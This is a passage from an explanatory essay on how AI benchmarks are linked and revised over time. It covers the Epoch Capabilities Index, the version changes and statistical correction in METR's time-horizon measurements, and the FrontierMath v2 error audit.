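Suppose that two of the ten shared items leaked before the newer models were trained, and that each therefore looks 2.0 units easier on the new scale. The average difficulty of the ten falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Because their average on the old scale is 0.5, the evaluator adds 0.1 to every new value instead of subtracting 0.3. If the test has many other items, the leak hardly affects the model's ability estimate of 1.9 on the new scale, but converting it to the old scale gives 2.0 instead of 1.6. Every new model looks 0.4 units better than it is, including on items that never leaked.

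The evaluator can catch this leak by comparing the items one at a time. Eight are 0.3 higher on the new scale and two are 1.7 lower, so the evaluator can drop those two and calculate the link from the other eight. If all ten leaked and became easier by the same amount, no item would stand out.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by running several models from before the leak on both versions of the test. Unlike a person, who learns and forgets things between tests, a stored model doesn't change. If the models' abilities average 1.0 on the old scale and 1.3 on the new one, the correction is again 0.3, and the leaked items can't have affected it. Developers eventually withdraw many of their old models, so the set should include open models that the evaluator can store.

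### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Linking two versions of a test takes some shared items or shared models. Epoch AI uses shared models to link dozens of different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind, and it became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

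where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the Rasch formula with two changes. It applies to whole benchmarks instead of single items, and α lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML (slope 0.08) but only 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A benchmark with a steep slope will probably saturate sooner.

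Hardly any model has been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If one group of models was tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, then B makes it possible to put A and C on the same scale. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. As with the Rasch model, the zero point is arbitrary, and here the size of a unit is too. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

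The index lets readers compare an early model with a recent one even though no single benchmark could measure both well. This works only if several assumptions are roughly true.

The method used by Ho and colleagues assumes that one number can summarise a model's capability. They concede that this assumption is false but find it useful. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than it predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes measuring four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI.

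The index also assigns each benchmark a single difficulty for all models and dates. If a benchmark leaks in 2025, later models will score higher on it, and the index will count some of that advantage as capability. Changing the harness can have the same effect, and Ho and colleagues say that many of the scores they took from other sources came from running different models with different software.

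A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate until enough models score well above zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost every model still scored near zero on them. Saturation, when models score near the maximum, creates a similar problem. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after an adjustment, lie between 10 and 90 per cent. As benchmarks saturate, the strongest models will have fewer scores in that range.

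The links between benchmarks also need to be strong. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organisation, too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones to compare the two versions' scores directly.

A long chain of links also accumulates error. If five independent links each have a standard error of 2 points, the chain has a standard error of about 4.5 points (2 × √5). A 3-point difference between two models scored on the same tests might be real, but the same difference between models from 2023 and 2026 might be only linking error.

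### METR's time horizons

METR measures models on a single suite of tasks, so it has to keep extending the suite. In January 2026 it released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 (METR, 2026). The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people doing only 5 of those 31 tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates.

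The same models got different time horizons on the new version:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR had also moved to a new harness, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes with the old harness to 270 with the new one, so the new harness doesn't explain the rise to 320. All these differences are small compared with the margins of error, though. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes under version 1.0 and 170 to 729 under version 1.1.

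The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of old models fell and those of recent models rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so the estimated growth in horizons went from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. The new trend may well be the better estimate, but the change isn't evidence that progress accelerated, because the models in the table were the same before and after. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, nevertheless calls the faster progress the most relevant news from the update.

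METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones to draw a trend back to 2019.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March, just over a month after releasing version 1.1, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software fits a curve to each model's results:

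P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A penalty in the software had made every curve too shallow. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its success falls to 50 per cent at 12.7 hours if β is 1.2, but at 16 hours if β is 1. The mistake therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models, and correcting it cut recent ones by up to 20 per cent. The 320-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

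The curve matters this much because the best models now fail few of the tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the suite, reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five tasks from one source. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the horizon fell to 9 hours despite the better results, because the software could fit a steeper curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for this model as 5 to 66 hours.

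In May, METR added a notice to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its tasks are at least that long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

A later outside reanalysis of the data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for treating every doubling of the horizon as an equal step in ability.

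*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focuses on errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. If all of these times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and the public data aren't enough to check this.

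METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

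Tasks like this address an old complaint that METR tested only work a computer could score, but they also change what the suite measures. The evidence that supported automatic scoring on software tasks doesn't apply to researchers' opinions of a design, so METR needs to show how well its scorers agree, preferably when they don't know whether a person or a model produced the work.

### FrontierMath's corrections

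Epoch AI's problem with FrontierMath was errors in the existing items. Mathematicians wrote its problems in four tiers of difficulty, and most remain private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. People then checked the flags, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the result:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
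|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems (42 per cent). Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements.

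A model's score on version 1 therefore isn't comparable to another model's score on version 2, because part of the difference would come from the repairs. Epoch AI reran a selection of notable models on version 2, and anyone can compare those scores with newer ones. Epoch AI could also use its existing results to compare old and new models on the 31 Tier 4 problems that it neither corrected nor removed. With so few problems, a model's score has a margin of error of up to 18 points, so this comparison would reveal only large differences.

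An earlier repair shows that the amount of rerunning depends on what was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch AI found in January 2026. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded its stored answers. In the other, the question was wrong, so models had to answer it again. Epoch AI saved effort by rerunning only models that had scored above 10 per cent on the tier, which assumes that weaker models would also have failed the corrected problem.

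OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, in version 1, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25 per cent) and three of the ones OpenAI had (11 per cent), so there is no sign that access helped. However, eight successes are too few to detect a modest advantage, and the held-out problems may have been easier.

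QbitAI reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private ones, so 97.6 per cent matches 40 of 41. If so, Astra failed at most one held-out problem, and OpenAI's access can't explain much of the score. The result also suggests that the new answer key is nearly free of mistakes, since a model that works a problem honestly is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key.

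Tier 4 now supports the claim that the best models can solve very hard problems whose answers a program can check. It can't rank those models, and it never tested whether they can choose a worthwhile problem or write a proof that other mathematicians would accept.

### Revise often or keep the test fixed?

Every revision makes long-term comparison harder, and a test that changed each month would produce no usable trend. But an unchanged test can give a misleading trend as its items leak and its scores approach the ceiling. Leaving the errors in version 1 of FrontierMath would have preserved comparability, but scores would then have levelled off well below 100 per cent for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

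The best compromise is to correct errors when someone finds them, save other changes for occasional numbered versions, and run a fixed set of models on both the old and new versions at each release. A buyer choosing between current models can then use the new version alone, while someone studying progress can use the fixed set's scores to compare results across versions. Running ten old models again costs much less than writing a new test.

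Legal and company thresholds also need converting when a test is updated. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model solves 50 per cent of a hacking test, and every item in the next version of the test is 0.8 units harder on the Rasch scale. A model exactly at the old threshold will solve only 31 per cent of the new items. If the developer keeps the figure of 50 per cent, it weakens its promise, because a model must be more capable before the safeguards apply.

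Version numbers and change logs let outsiders notice such changes. METR labels its estimates 1.0 or 1.1 and dates every addition and correction. Epoch AI keeps the old version of FrontierMath online beside the new one. Android Developers' *Changelog*, for a benchmark of programming tasks, records that the benchmark moved to a new framework on 8 July 2026, the same day it archived several older models and added newer ones. If a maker changes frameworks without running some of the same models on both, nobody can tell how much of a later change in scores came from the move.

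Akhtar and colleagues advise makers to write down in advance when they will revise or retire a test. For a suite like METR's, the conditions might be:

- Stop ranking the top models when the gap between first and fifth is within the margin of error.
- Replace exact estimates with "at least 16 hours" when a model's horizon passes that length.
- Repeat the review of traces whenever agents get a new tool.
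- Compare scores with and without any item that appears online.

METR's notice about 16 hours works like the second of these, although METR added it only after a model had reached the limit. The notice was in place a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, so readers already had a reason to distrust the two higher estimates for that model.
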